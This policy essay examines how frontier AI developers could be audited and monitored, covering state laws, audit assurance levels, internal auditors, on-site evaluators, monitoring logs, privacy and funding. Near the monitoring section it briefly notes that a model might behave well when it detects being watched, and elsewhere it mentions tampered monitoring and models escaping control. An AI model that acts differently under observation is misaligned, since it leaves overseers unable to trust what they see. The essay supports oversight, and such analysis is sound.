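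The American laws may not survive in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and his administration wants Congress to override them. Illinois allows federal rules to replace its own, but only if they also require independent audits. The administration has announced plans to test frontier models before release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* objected that early accounts of the plan did not mention auditing or assessing systems after release.

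### Lessons from toys, cars and nursing homes

Whether an audit like Illinois's will find anything depends on the details of its design, and other industries have already tried different designs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 American audit schemes in areas such as children's products, company accounts and nursing homes. It looks at who picks the target, how independent the auditor is, what access the auditor gets, what training and standards apply, and what happens after the audit.

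Their best evidence is a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the factory they audited. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Inspectors learned more about the quality of care in nursing homes from surprise visits than from announced ones.

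Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is selective, and car exhaust is much easier to measure than the risk that a model will escape control. If anything, that difficulty makes the auditor's independence more important, because a vague standard leaves more room for judgements that favour the company. Raji and colleagues warn that an auditor may be little different from the company's own staff if the company picks and pays the auditor and controls the audit's scope and access.

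Illinois avoids part of this problem because the law sets the scope and gives the auditor a right of access. However, in every third-party scheme in the survey where the company picked and paid its auditor, an official body had to accredit the auditor. Illinois asks for "demonstrated competence" and experience with experts in frontier safety, but the Senate's text creates no body to check that an auditor has them or to bar one who does poor work.

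### How sure an auditor can be

Readers of an audit also need to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can see | What could still mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Untrue statements by the company |
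| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Key systems with their safeguards removed, samples of logs, safety documents, staff | Problems in whatever they did not sample, and clever fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions as they happen | Tampered monitoring, or collusion |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise visits | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

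They recommend the limited level as a minimum for all frontier AI, and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The top two levels, high and very high, were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They guess that the high level might be ready in early 2027 and the very high level in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

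METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic doesn't fully match any one level. The staff interviews and internal results resemble the moderate level, but even a limited audit would include tests of the model, which METR did not run. Anyone assigning the assessment a numbered level would have to specify which part of the work reached it.

The proposal explains well how an accurate audit can mislead. An auditor might test a company's public chatbot and correctly find that it refuses to write malicious code, while the company's engineers use a version that has no filter and can log in to the company's servers. Readers of the audit would learn little about the company's riskiest system. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make decisions.

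They also want an auditor's findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. The auditor would list those conditions, for example that the model has no access to the web, and the conclusion would lapse the day the company switched that access on. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to watch settings that change from day to day. Neither the GAO's tracker nor the Australian ombudsman's follow-up has a similar expiry rule, so a closed recommendation stays closed even if the agency later buys a different system.

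If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as financial auditors can already do. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the firms that audit American companies' accounts.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already evaluate AI companies and would probably get more work if governments adopted the plan. That is a reason to have someone else set the standards and decide who qualifies, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

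### An auditor who answers to the board

Large companies usually have an internal audit department, whose staff examine the company's controls and report to its board of directors, not to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department in which a chief audit executive would propose a yearly audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it.

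The auditors could work at three levels. They could test the model itself, for instance by checking whether its filters block dangerous requests. They could examine the systems around it, such as access controls, logs and incident response. Or they could review governance, including who can delay a release and whether anyone has overruled a safety committee. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Governance reviews cost less and stay current longer, but a company with excellent committees can still release a dangerous model.

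Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases and might examine none of them in time. They suggest auditing different subjects at different intervals and adding quick reviews when something important changes.

They also favour a mixed team, in which a permanent internal chief brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The chief could let employees see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need. The specialists could work in a clean room, a closed environment from which they cannot take data, or have access for a limited time.

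Internal auditors could see more than almost any outsider and could start work without negotiating a contract. But the board controls what happens to their findings. A US inspector general must publish recommendations, while a company's directors can keep an internal auditor's report private. The risk that they will do so is greater in a company whose founder dominates the board. An internal audit would protect the public better if the law also required the auditors to tell a regulator about serious problems that the board had failed to fix.

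The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, goes part of the way toward standing inspection. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or a similar body. They can choose whether an internal department or an outside firm does the assessment.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

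In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier developers. He combined this with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

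An evaluator based at the company can see evidence in time to influence a decision. A yearly auditor might read in the minutes that managers released a model despite a worrying test result. An on-site evaluator could have read that result the week it came out and asked for another test. They would also hear about tests that the company dropped, which may never appear in any document an auditor thinks to request.

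The proposed wait would give evaluators time to work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks (77 days), so a review of the same length would fit into 90 days but not 60. That assessment covered only how fast the company's research was moving. Evaluators would have to do much of their work before the wait began, which is easier if they are already working on site.

Developers that break the state laws risk a fine. The plan differs from those laws most in its power to block training, which would also make the evaluators' job harder. A company may be fairly open if it expects a critical report only to embarrass it, but its staff will be more careful about what they put in writing if the report could stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Australian officials withheld legal advice even from an ombudsman who could only make recommendations.

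Working closely with a company for years also makes it harder to criticise. Raji and colleagues cite supplier audits in which familiarity seems to have made auditors more lenient, but evaluators also need time to learn how a complicated company works. Financial auditing handles this by replacing the lead partner periodically while keeping the same firm, though the evidence that rotation helps is mixed. Brundage and colleagues would also require a waiting period before an auditor could join a developer or a developer's employee could become an auditor.

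Anthropic already hosts a METR team by agreement. A law along the lines Amodei suggests would have to specify who employs the evaluators, whether they can publish without the company's consent, and what they can do when a manager refuses to show them something. The current agreement leaves these matters to goodwill.

### What continuous monitoring would need

Even evaluators inside a company cannot watch millions of conversations. They need records, a way to learn of accidents, permission to read private material and enough people to read it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects obstacles to monitoring for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report records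 what practitioners find hard, but does not measure how often monitoring fails.

Useful logs would record which version of a model was running, what instructions and tools it had, which filters were on and what it did. These details are scattered across many servers and often several companies. If a travel agency's AI assistant started booking the wrong dates after a model update, the developer's log might contain a correctly formatted booking request, while the customer's complaint would be in the agency's log. An inspector would need both logs, linked by a shared reference number like those on Chicago's gunshot alerts, to connect the complaint to the update.

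Inspectors also need to know how a model normally behaves. If its refusal rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent in a month, the model may have become worse, or its users may be making more requests that it should refuse. Workshop participants wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for action. They also complained that monitoring methods lacked trusted standards, and that measures designed for one use often do not suit another.

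Incident reports could reveal harm that the logs miss, but practitioners do not agree on what an AI incident is or where to report one. Existing databases each use their own criteria, and the veterans' hospitals' reporting form, for example, had no AI category. Companies also have little reason to report incidents voluntarily. Some harms are too thinly spread for anyone to report. If an assistant gives slightly worse advice to a million people, perhaps none of them will notice.

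Privacy is the most difficult requirement, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and finances. Removing names does not always protect them, since the time and details of a conversation can identify someone. Contracts with business customers may also prevent a developer from sharing their data. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that shows staff patterns of use but not individual conversations. Rao and colleagues note that Clio cannot definitively establish what a user intended, and that stronger privacy protections leave less detail.

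A law could let inspectors start with such summaries and open individual conversations only after giving a written reason, in a system that records each one they open. They would then see little about most users but could still investigate a suspicious pattern. Someone would have to check those records for the rule to protect users.

People then have to read the evidence. If a developer handles 10 million agent sessions a day and its software flags one in 10,000, staff have 1,000 sessions to examine each day. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. Raising the threshold would save money but miss some real problems. Another AI model could do the first reading, though inspectors would need to test how often it missed something. Rao and colleagues also cite concerns that a model might behave well when it detects that someone is watching, so the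 monitors may need checks that the model cannot recognise.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons not to publish how they train their models, but they can show auditors this information without making it public. Raji and colleagues found that every audit scheme they studied gave auditors some access to confidential material. NIST has long tested companies' face recognition software through an interface that hides the underlying model. Companies also show sensitive documents to financial auditors and potential buyers.

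The argument is stronger for the final report. Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Illinois requires a developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits, and to keep the unredacted text. These requirements will discourage careless redactions, but a reader still cannot tell whether a redacted passage was secret or merely embarrassing. Letting a regulator read the full report in confidence would fix much of this problem, and legislators considered doing so in SB 1047.

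Security is a better reason for limiting access than commercial secrecy, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Every laptop with access to sensitive material gives thieves another possible way in, and METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. But auditors rarely need to take the weights away. They can run tests on the company's own machines, and different members of a team can see different parts of the evidence.

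Some of the more ambitious technical solutions are still immature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer, but only on small models that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Simpler precautions, such as barring the auditor from copying logs or taking notes, can weaken the audit because nobody can later repeat the analysis. A company could keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor examined, so that a second auditor could check the work without the material leaving the building.

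### Finding and paying the auditors

Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to hire people who understand AI well enough to monitor it. Audits may need fewer people than this suggests. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. At that rate, studying five questions at each of six developers every year would take about 18 people. Testing models and monitoring them continuously would take many more, and the developers are trying to hire the same specialists and usually offer higher pay.

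Some parts of an audit don't need such rare skills. Gomez and colleagues point out that ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work on access controls, logs and incident response. The Dutch auditors found serious faults at Customs by asking who could change a risk profile and whether a log would record the change. But auditors with only these skills could not judge whether a company had tried hard enough to make its model reveal a dangerous ability. Illinois has given developers until 2028 to find auditors who can judge this, and companies that wait will have few to choose from.

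The problem of who pays auditors is easier to solve. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the states' oversight offices. A legislature could collect audit fees the same way and let the office assign the auditors. If five developers each paid $1 million into a fund instead of to their own auditors, their costs would stay the same, but none could replace an auditor who had criticised it. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor only at their high level of assurance, but the evidence from factories suggests requiring this at lower levels too.

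Auditors paid from a public fund would instead depend on whoever controlled the fund and could cut off their money, as the White House nearly did to the inspectors general's council. Donations, which pay for most of METR's work, depend on a few donors staying interested. A levy fixed in the statute would be safer than either, though legislators could still change the statute.

### The charge of regulatory capture

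Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company's chief executive asks for regulation, especially as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Large companies already have the lawyers and safety staff needed to comply with new rules, while a smaller rival would have to hire them.

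The cost of audits is weak evidence for the charge. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a developer that had just reached the $500 million threshold, and 0.005 per cent of the revenue of one with $20 billion. The smaller company's share is 40 times as large, but the expense is minor for both. Illinois's law would not require an audit of developers below the threshold. The full burden will be larger than these figures because developers must also prepare for the audit, which may cost more than the auditor's fee.

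Amodei's proposed wait could hurt the leading companies most, because they will usually be the first to have a much stronger model. But it could also help them, because a company that had used its best model freely before the law took effect would keep what it had gained, while a rival that caught up later would have to wait. The size of this advantage would depend on how the law defined "much stronger". Comparing a new model with the company's own last model would slow a rival that was catching up quickly, while comparing it with the best model on the market would mostly not affect that rival.

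Capture could also come through less visible decisions, such as who writes the audit standards and who may become an auditor. Data & Society criticised a proposed White House working group on AI oversight because it would reportedly include only government and industry. Raji and colleagues wanted accreditation to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics. If the developers' preferred evaluators wrote the standards and then got most of the work, Sacks would have a stronger case against the audits than he has now. But the companies would still have influence if inspection were abandoned, because they would then be the only ones checking their models.
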